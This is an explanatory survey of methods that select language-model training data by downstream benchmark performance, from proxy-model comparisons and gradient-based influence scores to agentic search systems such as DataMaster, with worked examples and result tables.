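# Choosing Training Data by Downstream Performance Alone

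## Training data, benchmarks and the case for judging data by results

In machine learning, data selection means choosing which documents from a large collection to train a language model on, and in what mix. Developers have usually judged the text itself and kept whatever looked clean, well written or informative. They can also train a model on the selected data, test it on chosen tasks, and judge the data by how well the model does. Some automated systems now select data using only these test results.

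Building a language model usually takes two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a huge body of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so that it follows instructions or handles a particular kind of work. Data selection matters in both stages because raw web text is full of spam, menus and copyright notices, and a collection of post-training examples can contain millions when the developer wants only a few thousand.

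A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. Developers keep test questions separate from training data, and they normally divide their data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to make choices, such as which of two filters to use. They don't use the test set until those choices are final, because any choice based on validation scores is also influenced by the quirks of the validation questions.

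How data is divided into training, validation and test sets depends on which shortcuts the division must prevent. In *CALIMEM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how single changes to a protein affect its function. They used an existing division of each protein's positions into five groups, with three for training, one for validation and one for testing. A model therefore could not do well on the validation set by memorizing positions from the training set.

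### The score of a data policy

Call all the data from which a developer may choose the candidate pool, and call a rule or program that picks a training set out of it a data policy, written π. The policy yields a dataset D_π. A fixed training procedure T takes a starting model M0 and trains it on D_π. An evaluation E then tests the trained model and returns a number, the downstream score:

S(π) = E(T(M0, D_π))

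The notation S(π) follows Li and colleagues, and other papers use different letters for the same quantity. For example, in *DsDM*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) look for the subset of a given size that gives the trained model the lowest expected error on a set of target tasks. The error is "expected" because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models and scores.

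Suppose a small team wants a model that answers school science questions. It has a million candidate web pages but can train on only 100,000. The benchmark has 200 questions with four options each. Policy A picks pages at random, and the resulting model gets 92 questions right, so S(A) is 46%. Policy B keeps the pages that most resemble encyclopaedia articles, and the model gets 90 right, so S(B) is 45%. Policy C keeps pages in which somebody answers a question, and the model gets 104 right, so S(C) is 52%. The team chooses C. Since guessing would give 25%, researchers often rescale such results so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. On that scale, C has (52 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.36 and A has 0.28.

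The team never had to define a good page, but it learned only how 100,000 pages performed together, not what any single page contributed. It tried just three policies, and the number of ways to pick 100,000 pages from a million has more than 140,000 digits. Scoring one dataset is straightforward, as Engstrom and colleagues point out, but finding the best one this way would mean training a model on every possible subset. Every practical method therefore searches a small fraction of the subsets or estimates scores without full training.

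### Why judge data by results

One reason to judge data by results is that "quality" means little without a specified task. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) asks how anyone would rank a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article against each other. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) accordingly defines data quality as usefulness in training, rather than fluency, cleanliness or diversity.

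Even when the task is known, the way a text looks can also be a poor guide to its value as training data. Engstrom and colleagues trained small models on selections from about 217 million pieces of web text and tested them on four tasks. Two standard filters, which favour text resembling the target task, did not reliably beat random selection. For two of the tasks, trivia questions and questions about algorithms, the selections that produced the best models often contained what looked like nonsense.

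The other reason is that in a controlled comparison, where M0, T and E stay the same, any difference between S(A) and S(B) comes from the data, apart from chance. Much earlier work lacked this control. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) complained in *DataComp-LM* that researchers often compared datasets using models that also differed in architecture, computing budget or training settings, so nobody could tell whether the better model was better because of its data.

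Their remedy was a public testbed with a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and five scales of experiment, from models with 412 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to about 7 billion. A participant picks a scale, builds a dataset, trains a model on it using the fixed recipe for that scale, and tests the model on 53 tasks. To compare datasets, the team relied heavily on a score it named CORE, an average over 22 of those tasks that give fairly steady results even for small models, rescaled as in the science example.

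Li and colleagues used this setup to compare several filters, training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the data each filter kept. The table shows the models' CORE scores out of 100.

| Filter | What it keeps | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond basic cleaning | Everything left after rule-based cleaning and removal of duplicates | 27.5 |
| PageRank | Pages from the sites most central in the web's network of links | 26.1 |
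| Semantic deduplication | One document from each group with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier on embeddings | Pages that a classifier favours, judging by numerical summaries of their meaning | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | Pages that a language model, when prompted, rates as suitable for training | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Pages whose text a small language model finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | Pages on which a small language model is confident about the next word | 29.2 |
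| fastText classifier | Pages whose words and word pairs resemble a set of good examples | 30.2 |

The winner, fastText, was close to the crudest method on the list. It is trained on two sets of documents, one labelled good and one drawn from ordinary web text, and uses little more than which words and pairs of words occur. It beat the runner-up by one point, and the team acknowledged that it had not sufficiently explored how much scores vary between runs, so the exact order near the top deserves little weight. The choice of good examples mattered far more. In a comparison using 7-billion-parameter models, the score was 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia, which most people would have chosen, and 41.0 when they combined instruction-following examples with popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

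*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* notes that the winning collection came from trial and error against benchmarks. The result is therefore due partly to a simple classifier and partly to the performance feedback that shaped it before the final comparison.

Li and colleagues also tested whether people could identify good training data by reading it. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors labelled about 500 documents as good or bad for training, with three labels for each document. The annotators agreed 71% of the time on average. The team then measured how often each filter ranked a random document that the majority had labelled good above a random one labelled bad. AskLLM did best, at about 82%, yet the model trained on its selection had a CORE score of only about 28.5, while models trained on the selections of several fastText filters scored above 31.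 The best and worst fastText filters matched the human labels about equally well, at roughly 73%. Agreement with people was therefore a poor guide to which filter would produce the better model. The team suspected that human curators choose too narrow a range of text, but did not test this. The study covered too few documents and filters to show how far the finding extends.

*DataSense-Bench* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether frontier AI models can judge training data where people cannot. The models worked as agents, acting in repeated steps with tools such as a terminal, and had a pool of examples and four hours with a GPU. They could analyse the data and run the base model on it, but could not train the model. Each agent had to pick five groups of examples and rank them by how much a 4-billion-parameter model would gain from each. The researchers then trained the model on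 the groups. On tool-use tasks, the agents' top choices beat random selection by between 0.35 and 1.78 percentage points. On terminal tasks, the differences ranged from −0.55 to +0.99 points. Six agents attempted both kinds of task, and none identified the best of its own five groups in every run. The five groups may have been nearly equal in value, which would make them hard to rank. Still, the agents' elaborate analysis helped little, and training the model showed which groups were best when inspecting the data had not.

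### The same recipe, a different model

Standard recipes for cleaning and balancing data might avoid the computation that all this training requires. Biologists, for instance, have many that are published and widely used. In *CALIMEM*, Li and colleagues tested how well such recipes work across different datasets and models. They assembled 55 tasks, each pairing a biological dataset with a particular model, and drew 12 recipes from the literature for each type of problem. Every recipe had to keep exactly half the pool, so that none could do better by using more data.

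The most striking case is batch integration, which combines cells measured in different experiments so that technical differences do not hide the biology. On one dataset, the researchers ranked the 12 recipes separately by the results of two autoencoders, networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. The two models used different methods to remove the differences between experiments, and the recipe that came 1st for one came 11th for the other.

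One possible reason for reversals like this is that models treat rare cell types differently. A recipe that evens out the number of cells of each type can help a model that otherwise neglects rare types, but it only discards useful cells if the model already gives rare types extra weight. However, averaged over the batch-integration tasks, the 12 recipes' scores had a standard deviation of just 0.56 points out of 100, so a gap of ten places in the ranking may reflect only a small difference in performance.

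On average, the recipes did no better than random subsets of the same size. Their mean score was lower than that of the random subsets in four of the five types of problem, most clearly for predicting the effects of protein changes (32.6 against 34.2), and almost identical in the fifth. This average is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the 12 recipes were never seriously recommended. One protein recipe keeps mainly the variants that do not work, an idea borrowed from a test of how well models generalise. A recipe for DNA variants keeps the easiest negative examples as a contrast to the hardest. On some datasets, a quality threshold excluded nothing, so the recipe selected a random subset.

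Even if these objections hold, how well a data recipe works still depends on the model. When Li and colleagues picked the best of the 12 recipes separately for each task, it beat the random subsets in all five types of problem. The list therefore included good recipes, but the researchers could identify them only by training the model in question. A controlled comparison thus measures how well data works with the particular model tested. Smaller changes to the set-up may matter less. In *DataComp-LM*, three datasets ranked in the same order on CORE under five different combinations of training settings.

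### Informative, sufficient, and reliable under pressure

Results like these support performance feedback, but they are easy to overinterpret. Let V(π) stand for what a developer wants from a model trained on the data, which is that it be useful in real work, behave safely, and handle tasks that no benchmark includes. There are three different claims about S and V to distinguish.

The modest claim is that the score is *informative*, meaning that among policies people devise for ordinary reasons, those with a higher S tend to have a higher V. The evidence is encouraging but indirect. Across ten datasets, Li and colleagues found that CORE scores from 412-million-parameter models correlated at 0.885 with scores from models about 17 times as large. A small run took 26 GPU-hours and a large one took 3,700. A small model can therefore serve as a proxy model, whose score stands in for the full-size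 model's. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had an agent search overnight for a selection rule using a small proxy, and the rule it found also improved CORE at larger scales. Both findings are useful, but they show only that S at a small scale predicts S at a large one. Inferring V from S still requires a judgement about the benchmarks.

*DataComp-LM* supplies a counterexample to the much stronger claim that the score is *sufficient*, meaning that two policies with the same S are equally good and nothing else about the data needs checking. Its 53 tasks did not incorporate safety, fairness in general or performance across languages, and its models lagged on code and mathematics, which the team attributed to its focus on language understanding. Two datasets could tie on CORE and differ widely on any of these. Systems that search with the score alone act as if it were sufficient,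 but that design choice does not show that the score captures everything. Du, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DataMaster*, describe downstream performance as their agent's "sole quality signal", and *Pioneer Agent* (2026) reports a system with the same kind of guidance.

The third claim is that the score *stays informative when somebody optimises it*. This does not follow from the modest claim. A correlation across ten datasets describes how S and V are related in typical cases, but a search through thousands of policies returns the most extreme case it can find, where the correlation may not hold. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. In data selection, this would mean that the harder a search pushes S upward, the less safely a developer can infer a high V from a high S.

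## How performance feedback is turned into data choices

Each value of S(π) requires a training run, and a search may need thousands of values. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used about 820,000 GPU-hours to compare 25 datasets, with models of at most about a billion parameters. Using even smaller models helps only up to a point, because small models often do no better than guessing on a hard benchmark such as MMLU, and their scores then can't distinguish good data from bad. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto, 2025) estimates that using repeated training to measure how data affects such a benchmark can cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

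Researchers have developed several substitutes that need less compute. Most of them replace the benchmark score with *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If a model gives the actual next token probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, and its loss on a text is the average over the tokens. Validation loss is the loss on text kept out of training. It suits small experiments because it improves gradually even while a small model still gets nearly every benchmark question wrong. But a lower loss does not always lead to more correct answers, which are what a developer wants.

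### Comparing datasets on a proxy model

The simplest shortcut is to rank a few candidate datasets with a proxy model and train the full-size model on the highest-ranked one, as *DataComp-LM* does.

A score finer than accuracy can make the small models more informative. For example, a proxy model might give the right answer to a question a probability of 10% after training on one dataset and 20% after training on another, while a wrong answer stays at 50%. Both models get the question wrong, so accuracy shows no difference, even though the second model is closer to getting it right. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked datasets by the average probability of the right answer, small models predicted which of two datasets would do better about 80% of the time on two programming benchmarks, compared with little better than a coin toss when using accuracy. The change did not help on two mathematics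 benchmarks.

Direct comparison can only choose among datasets that already exist, and it requires a training run for each. A filter with ten settings, each with five possible values, gives almost 10 million candidates.

### Predicting the results of untried settings

In *QuaDMix*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of tiny models on data chosen with different settings of a selection policy, then used the results to predict how other settings would perform. The policy sorts web pages into 26 topics and, within each topic, combines the scores of three existing quality filters into one. Pages that score well enter the training set, sometimes more than once, and pages below a cutoff almost never do. Seven numbers per topic control the weight of each filter, the cutoff and how quickly sampling falls off with quality, for a total of 182.

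The team drew 3,000 random combinations of these settings and built a dataset from each. It trained a 1-million-parameter model on each dataset for 1 billion tokens, which took one GPU-hour per model, and measured the model's validation loss. It then fitted LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict the loss from the settings. A prediction takes almost no compute, so the team could evaluate another 100,000 combinations without training more models. It averaged the ten combinations with the lowest predicted loss and used the resulting policy to select data for a 530-million-parameter model.

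That model averaged 39.0 on nine benchmarks, against 32.3 for random selection and 37.4 for the best of the three filters used alone. The small runs in the search took 3,000 GPU-hours, more than the roughly 2,300 used to train the final model, so the search is worthwhile only if developers reuse the policy or train a much larger model. Liu and colleagues concede that random guesses in so large a space will probably find a local optimum, where the settings beat similar ones but not every alternative.

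The average of 39.0 came from a search that minimised loss on a collection of instructions and answers. The average rose to 39.5 when the team instead used training questions from five of the nine benchmarks in its final test, so the choice of validation text affects the result. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, the second policy had the lower predicted loss, but the final model's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 56.1%. This small difference could be due to chance, though the regression was also less accurate for HellaSwag than for the other four benchmarks.

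### Correlations across existing models

Thrush and colleagues select data using public language models instead of training their own. They test each model on a benchmark and measure its loss on web pages. If the models with a low loss on a website also tend to do well on the benchmark, text from that website may be worth training on.

The team took 90 public models and 9,841 websites. For each website j it computed a correlation score:

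γ_j = Σ sign(y_k − y_l) × (rank_j(k) − rank_j(l)), summed over all pairs of different models k and l

Here y_k is model k's error rate on the benchmark, and the sign is +1 if model k makes more errors than model l and −1 if it makes fewer. The rank is the model's position when all the models are sorted from lowest to highest loss on the website.

Suppose models A, B and C have error rates of 30%, 40% and 50%. On one website, their losses put them in the same order, with ranks 1, 2 and 3. The pairs AB, AC and BC contribute 1, 2 and 1, and since the sum counts each pair in both directions, γ is 8. On another website, the ranks are 2, 3 and 1, so the worst model predicts the text best. The pairs contribute 1, −1 and −2, which makes γ −4, so the method gives the first website priority.

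The method takes websites from the top of the ranking, using each page once, until it has enough text. It then trains a fastText classifier to distinguish pages on the chosen websites from other pages, so that it can select pages individually.

The mathematical argument for this assumes that benchmark error rises and falls with a weighted sum of a model's losses on different websites. If no weight is negative, training on websites in proportion to their weights lowers the sum that predicts the error. But the weights come from correlations among models that differ in size, design and much else, so a website could rank highly because good models predict it well, even if training on it does little to improve a model.

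Thrush and colleagues tested their method by training 160-million-parameter models on data selected in seven ways, including their own, and ranking the seven on each of eight benchmarks. Their method's average rank was 1.75, where 1 is best. The winning filter from *DataComp-LM* averaged 3.75 in its standard form, which keeps only English, but half the benchmarks were in other languages. When the researchers matched the language to the task by hand, the filter's average rank improved to 1.375, better than their own method's.

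They also announced their plan for larger tests, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, before running them. Their method beat the *DataComp-LM* filter on CORE when it started from a lightly processed pool, but it brought no benefit on a pool that had already been heavily filtered. They could have predicted this from the correlations, because nearly all the websites in the filtered pool had coefficients between 0.29 and 0.33, which gave the method little basis for choosing among them.

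Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, apply the same idea to single documents. Their method, PreSelect, uses six Llama models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and an average benchmark score for each. For each of the 15 possible pairs of models, it checks whether the model with the better benchmark score also has the lower loss on the document. The share of pairs for which this holds is the document's *predictive strength*, so a document for which it holds in 12 pairs scores 0.8. The team computed this for 900,000 documents, took about 200,000 from each end of the ranking, and trained a fastText classifier on them to score the rest of the pool.

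A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens chosen by PreSelect averaged 33.4 on seven tasks. A model trained on ten times as many random tokens averaged 31.3, and one trained on data chosen by the *DataComp-LM* filter averaged 31.2. With 3 billion parameters, PreSelect still beat that filter, 39.5 to 37.8. These results are strong for a measure that can take only 16 values. But because all six models used to compute it belong to the Llama family, the measure may largely identify text that bigger Llama models predict better than smaller ones.

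In the same comparison, perplexity correlations scored 28.6, barely above the 28.1 for random selection of the same number of tokens. This may understate the method, because Shum and colleagues tested the version that picks whole websites. They argue that this version admits poor pages from good websites and discards too many websites. Thrush and colleagues had obtained slightly better results with the page-by-page classifier.

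### Estimating the effect of one example

A developer who has a few sample questions from a target task can use *gradients* to estimate how much each training example would help the model answer them. A model's gradient on an example has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on that example changes as that parameter increases.

Let θ stand for all the parameters, ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on a training example z, and z′ for a validation example. A basic training step on z moves the parameters against the gradient:

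θ_new = θ − η∇ℓ(z; θ)

The *learning rate* η controls the size of the step. For a small step, the change in the validation loss is roughly the validation gradient multiplied by the movement of the parameters, which gives the first-order influence formula:

ℓ(z′; θ_new) − ℓ(z′; θ) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(z′; θ) · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

The dot means that one multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the products.

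Suppose a model has two parameters, the learning rate is 0.1, and the gradient on the validation question is (2, −1). If the first training example has the gradient (1.5, 0.5), the dot product of the two gradients is 2 × 1.5 + (−1) × 0.5 = 2.5, so training on this example should lower the validation loss by about 0.25. If a second example has the gradient (−1, 2), the dot product is −4, so training on it should raise the loss by about 0.4. The developer would keep the first example and drop the second without training on either.

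*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapted this formula to post-training. It estimates an example's effect over a whole run by adding up the estimates from several stages of training. The model's state at each stage depends on the training data, which has not been chosen yet, so *LESS* first trains the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool and uses saved copies of that model to make the estimates.

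LESS makes two more changes to adapt the estimate to real language models. Developers usually train these models with Adam, a procedure that adjusts each step using earlier gradients, so LESS uses Adam's step in place of the plain gradient. Examples with short answers also tend to have larger gradients, which would lead LESS to select them too often. It therefore compares only the directions of the two vectors, not their magnitudes.

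For a pool of about 270,000 examples, computing the gradients took 48 hours on one GPU. The team compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers and stored the results in 17.7 gigabytes. After that, choosing data for a new task took less than a minute.

LESS can work from very few sample questions. For TydiQA, a reading comprehension test in nine languages, it used one question per language. Across three models and three benchmarks, training on the top-scoring 5% of the pool beat training on a random 5% by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and in five of the nine cases it also beat training on the whole pool. Given a Bengali question about a passage, methods that match words or meanings picked other Bengali texts, such as examples of hate-speech detection, while LESS picked an English example that also required finding an answer in a passage.

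The formula scores each example separately, so two copies of a high-scoring example get the same score, although the second would add little after the first. Xia and colleagues also warn that in post-training a lower validation loss does not always mean higher accuracy.

Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues, in *CoLoR-Filter*, estimate the value of a text without gradients by comparing two models. They train a small general model, make a copy, and train the copy further on examples from the target tasks. Each candidate text x then gets the score

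score(x) = loss of the specialised copy on x − loss of the general model on x

and the method keeps the texts with the lowest scores. If the general model has a loss of 3.1 on a page and the specialised copy 2.8, the score is −0.3, which counts in the page's favour. A simpler page might have losses of 2.0 and 2.1. The copy predicts it better than the first page, but the specialised training made it slightly harder to predict, so it scores 0.1 and ranks lower.

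The score is derived from Bayes' rule. The aim is to find the selection S that makes the task data D most probable for a model trained on S. Pr(D | S) equals Pr(S | D) × Pr(D) / Pr(S), and Pr(D) is the same for every selection, so the best S is the one whose probability increases by the largest factor once D is known. The two models estimate Pr(S | D) and Pr(S). To simplify the calculation, the researchers treat the texts in S as independent of one another, so the method, like LESS, does not favor varied selections.

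The team used two models of 150 million parameters to choose the data, and kept one text for every 64 it examined. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text matched one trained on 25 billion random tokens. It used one twenty-fifth as much data when the target was books, and one eleventh as much when the target was a set of eight question-answering tasks.

The saving in computation is smaller. By Brandfonbrener and colleagues' formula, scoring 64 candidates with two small models takes nearly eight times as much computation as training the large model on the one text selected. For the question-answering tasks, selection and training together therefore take only about a fifth less computation than training on random text, and counting the general model would reduce that saving further. However, scoring can run on many machines at once, and the computation it takes relative to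 training falls as the final model grows.

### Scorers trained through the training process

*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) trains a scorer network to rate text, rather than using an influence formula fixed in advance, and corrects the ratings based on how they affect another model's learning. The researchers first hold some text out of training. The 50-million-parameter scorer rates each text in a training batch, and a 400-million-parameter language model learns from the batch, with higher-rated texts given more weight. After two of these training steps, the researchers measure the language model's loss on the held-out text. They work backwards through both steps to calculate how a change in each rating would have changed that loss, and adjust the scorer accordingly.

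Repeating this many times, with eight language models to make the estimates more stable, produces a scorer that can rate any new text. Because the researchers can differentiate the loss, they get a correction for every rating, instead of the single number per run that a search using only final scores would give them. They could not do this directly with a count of correct answers.

Training the scorer took about 58% of the computation needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model. On the noisier collections, filtering then let a model of that size match an unfiltered run with up to 46.6% less computation, so a developer has to train more than one such model before the savings exceed the computation spent on the scorer. Filtering improved results in 73 of 84 comparisons across three collections, four model sizes and seven measures. On C4, a web collection that was already fairly clean, the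 gains were small and scores on some benchmarks fell.

Even so, Calian and colleagues trained the scorer to speed up learning on the same kind of text as the original collection, not to improve results on any benchmark. On the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, code and other sources, it gave low ratings to garbled characters and scanning errors, which most people would also remove, and to text in languages other than English. More than 97% of the Pile is English, so other languages contribute little to the average loss. A developer who wanted a multilingual model would need a different objective.

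### From the proxy model to the full-size model

Nearly all these methods use small models to choose data for larger ones. The right choice can change with size. Experiments reported in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* show this for benchmark-targeted ranking, which orders web pages by their resemblance to benchmark questions. The researchers kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of the text and fitted curves to the results of many training runs. With about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations for training, keeping 3% was best. Around 10²² it was 10%, and at 10²³ it was 30%. They summarised the trend as

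F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where F is the best percentage to keep and C the number of operations. This gives 4% at 10²⁰ and about 22% at 10²³, and the rounder figures are the nearest of the four shares in the experiment.

This is probably because a large model can learn from noisier and more varied text, while a small one does best if it uses its limited training on the most relevant pages. The 30% figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from runs that stopped short of 10²² operations. Taken literally, the formula would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The trend applies when developers increase the model size and the amount of text together. If they only train a model of fixed size for longer, the best share rises much more slowly.

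Calian and colleagues found that the best share of data to discard stayed the same from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, at 10% for C4, 50% for a less filtered version of C4 and 75% for the Pile. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but the two are compatible. Those models used only about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ operations, and benchmark-targeted ranking also favoured a single share, 3%, until the budget approached 10²¹. A filter that looks stable across several small models may therefore still be too strict for a much larger one.

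Magnusson and colleagues measured how often small training runs predict the better of two datasets. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. They used three random seeds, which set a model's starting parameters and the order of its data, for a total of 1,050 models. For every pair of datasets, they checked which one gave the 1-billion-parameter model with the higher average score on ten benchmarks, and whether results from smaller models favored the same dataset. Results from 150-million-parameter models did so about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and those models took roughly 2% as much computation to train.

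This accuracy is useful for the compute it takes, but 25 datasets make 300 pairs, so about 60 decisions were wrong. The average also hides large differences between benchmarks. Very small models could predict the results on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no model much smaller than the final one was useful. A benchmark predicts well if different datasets produce clearly different scores, or if repeated runs on the same dataset produce similar ones. Even at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points for some datasets. An automated search often compares minor variants of one policy, whose true scores may differ by less than that, so it will probably be right less than 80% of the time.

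Magnusson and colleagues tested eight versions of a method that trains models of several sizes on each dataset and extrapolates their performance to larger sizes. None led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single size with the same computing budget. Unlike a single-size ranking, extrapolation could reveal that a dataset which trails at small sizes will later overtake another. The curves did cross frequently, but the team found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

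Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object to training on every dataset with identical settings, which researchers do in nearly all such comparisons, including *DataDecide*, to make them fair. A company that has chosen its data will then tune the settings to suit it, so it wants the dataset that does best after tuning. In one test, they trained a 125-million-parameter model on the main *DataComp-LM* dataset and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. The original did better at one common learning rate, but a slight increase in the rate put the stricter version ahead.

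They explain the reversal by adding a second term to the influence formula. For one training step, the change in validation loss is approximately

−ηa + (η²/2)b

where a is the product of the two gradients, as before, and b measures how sharply the validation loss curves upward in the direction of the step. Suppose one dataset has a = 5 and b = 40, and another has a = 4 and b = 10. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.048 and the second by about 0.040, so the first is better. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first lowers it by 0.30 and the second by 0.35. The data did not change, but the winner did.

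Wang and colleagues propose training proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the second term almost vanishes. The proxy models learn less, but the ranking of datasets becomes steadier. They tested this on 23 datasets in more than 20,000 training runs, tuning the larger models separately for each dataset. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. At very low rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model. With standard rates, a team that trusted the top few recommendations could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best available.

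The evidence covers models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on each text once, so it does not show what happens at commercial scale or when data repeats. The remedy also has a drawback, because it makes the choice of validation text matter even more. At a very low learning rate, the ranking depends almost entirely on a, which reflects how closely the training data resembles the validation text for the model. The small run therefore becomes a more reliable guide to that particular text.

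The table compares the methods by the compute they need, the unit they select and the quantity they optimise. Only direct comparison can use benchmark accuracy itself, and only that of a small model.

| Method | Source | What it selects | Main cost of selection | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | Magnusson and colleagues | Whole datasets | One small training run per dataset | A small model's accuracy, or the probability it gives to right answers |
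| Regression on small runs | Liu and colleagues | Settings for filtering and mixing | 3,000 GPU-hours of training | Predicted validation loss of a 1-million-parameter model |
| Perplexity correlations | Thrush and colleagues | Websites, then pages | Running 90 existing models on sample pages | Correlation between loss on a website and benchmark error |
| PreSelect | Shum and colleagues | Documents | Running 6 existing models on 900,000 documents | Agreement between loss on a document and the models' benchmark ranking |
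| LESS | Xia and colleagues | Post-training examples | A warm-up run and 48 GPU-hours of gradients | Estimated fall in loss on a few sample questions |
| CoLoR-Filter | Brandfonbrener and colleagues | Short stretches of text | Training two small models and running both on every candidate | Fall in a text's loss after training on the target tasks |
| DataRater | Calian and colleagues | Documents | About 58% of a 1-billion-parameter training run | Loss on held-out text from the same collection |

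## Agents that search for data with the score as their only guide

The methods above follow procedures that researchers fixed in advance. In 2026, several groups instead gave the whole job of choosing data to an agent working in a cycle called a research loop. The agent writes a data policy, and a fixed program trains a model on the resulting data and returns its score. The agent then uses the score to revise the policy.

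Each attempt requires a complete training run, so these systems use small models, small datasets or both, and make tens of attempts instead of thousands. But the agent can find new datasets on the web, write its own cleaning code or combine two published methods, none of which a formula for ranking documents can do.

### DataMaster: a search tree over data

Du and colleagues designed DataMaster to improve the data for a learning algorithm that the agent may not change. The system searches over *data states*. A data state specifies the sources in use, the portion of each that goes into training, and the code that cleans the data and converts it into the form the algorithm needs. The goal is to find

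D* = arg max E(T, a0, D), over all D in Π_B(D0)

Here T is the task, a0 the fixed learning algorithm and E the score of the trained model. D0 is the starting data state, and Π_B(D0) is the set of data states the agent can reach from D0 within a budget B of time or computation. "Arg max" means the data state with the highest score. The agent quickly checks a dataset's relevance and format before trying it, but the score is the system's "sole quality signal" because the objective has no term for the accuracy, variety or safety of the data.

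The search forms a tree in which each node is one step of work that builds on its parent. In a *finding node*, the agent writes search queries based on the task, the metric and earlier failures, previews the results, and adds usable datasets to a shared data pool. In a *training node*, the agent picks datasets from the pool, sets their proportions, cleans them, writes the code to load them, and submits the result for training and scoring. A preview can't show whether a dataset will help, so the system follows each finding node with a batch of up to five training nodes that try different uses of the pool. A controller then uses the latest results to decide whether to keep refining the branch or look for more data.

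Every node also has a record in a Global Memory. The record covers what the agent found or built, the score, and what went wrong. A new node starts with the records of its parent and siblings, and the agent can look up any others. One branch can therefore reuse a dataset or a cleaning method from another.

To choose between branches, DataMaster calculates a priority for each:

priority = R / N + c × √(ln N_parent / N)

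N is the number of nodes that have run in the branch, R is the total reward they earned, and N_parent is the number that have run in the parent's branch. A training node's reward is its score. A successful finding node earns 0.01, and a failed node earns nothing. The first term is the mean reward, which favours branches that have done well. The second is an exploration bonus, which favours branches with few attempts. The rule adapts a standard solution to the problem of dividing a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts.

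Suppose branch A has run 8 nodes with a mean reward of 0.40, branch B has run 4 with a mean of 0.20, and the parent's count is 13. Early in the search, when c is 1.414, A's priority is 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20 and B's is 0.20 + 1.13 = 1.33, so the system continues with B even though its mean reward is half of A's. In the last 30% of the search, when c is 0.5, the same branches would have priorities of 0.40 + 0.28 = 0.68 and 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60, so the system would choose A. New nodes start with infinite priority, so they run before the system returns to any node it has already tried.

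Even with this bonus, a search can become lopsided. In a task on identifying plants from their leaves, one of the five main branches ended up with 23 of the 36 nodes.

### DataMaster's results

Du and colleagues gave DataMaster 12 hours per task and used the language model GLM-5 as the agent. Their first test, MLE-Bench Lite, consists of 22 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. DataMaster's best entry would have won a medal in 68.18% of the contests, up from 35.91%, and a gold medal in 45.45%, up from 22.73%.

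The best competing system, which searched for datasets and passed them to a coding agent, reached 59.09%, winning medals in two fewer contests than DataMaster. It took about 72 minutes per contest, compared with 719 for DataMaster. The starting figure of 35.91% is low partly because the researchers had removed the data-handling code from the initial program. When they left that code in, the medal rate rose from 45.45% to 72.73%, a smaller gain but a better final result.

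The second test, PostTrainBench, measures how well an agent can post-train a language model when it has to find all the data itself. Du and colleagues started from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model. The table compares DataMaster's results with those of the instruct model that Alibaba's staff produced from the same base. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Base model | DataMaster | Alibaba's instruct model |
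|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.00 | 3.33 | 6.66 |
| Arena-Hard Writing | Creative writing and following instructions | 0.48 | 21.93 | 44.84 |
| BFCL | Calling software functions correctly | 22.56 | 34.27 | 63.46 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 18.75 | 31.02 | 30.35 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 9.02 | 49.43 | 86.95 |
| HealthBench Easy | Medical questions | 0.00 | 34.93 | 35.76 |
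| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 8.53 | 43.29 | 60.36 |
| Average | | 8.47 | 31.17 | 46.91 |

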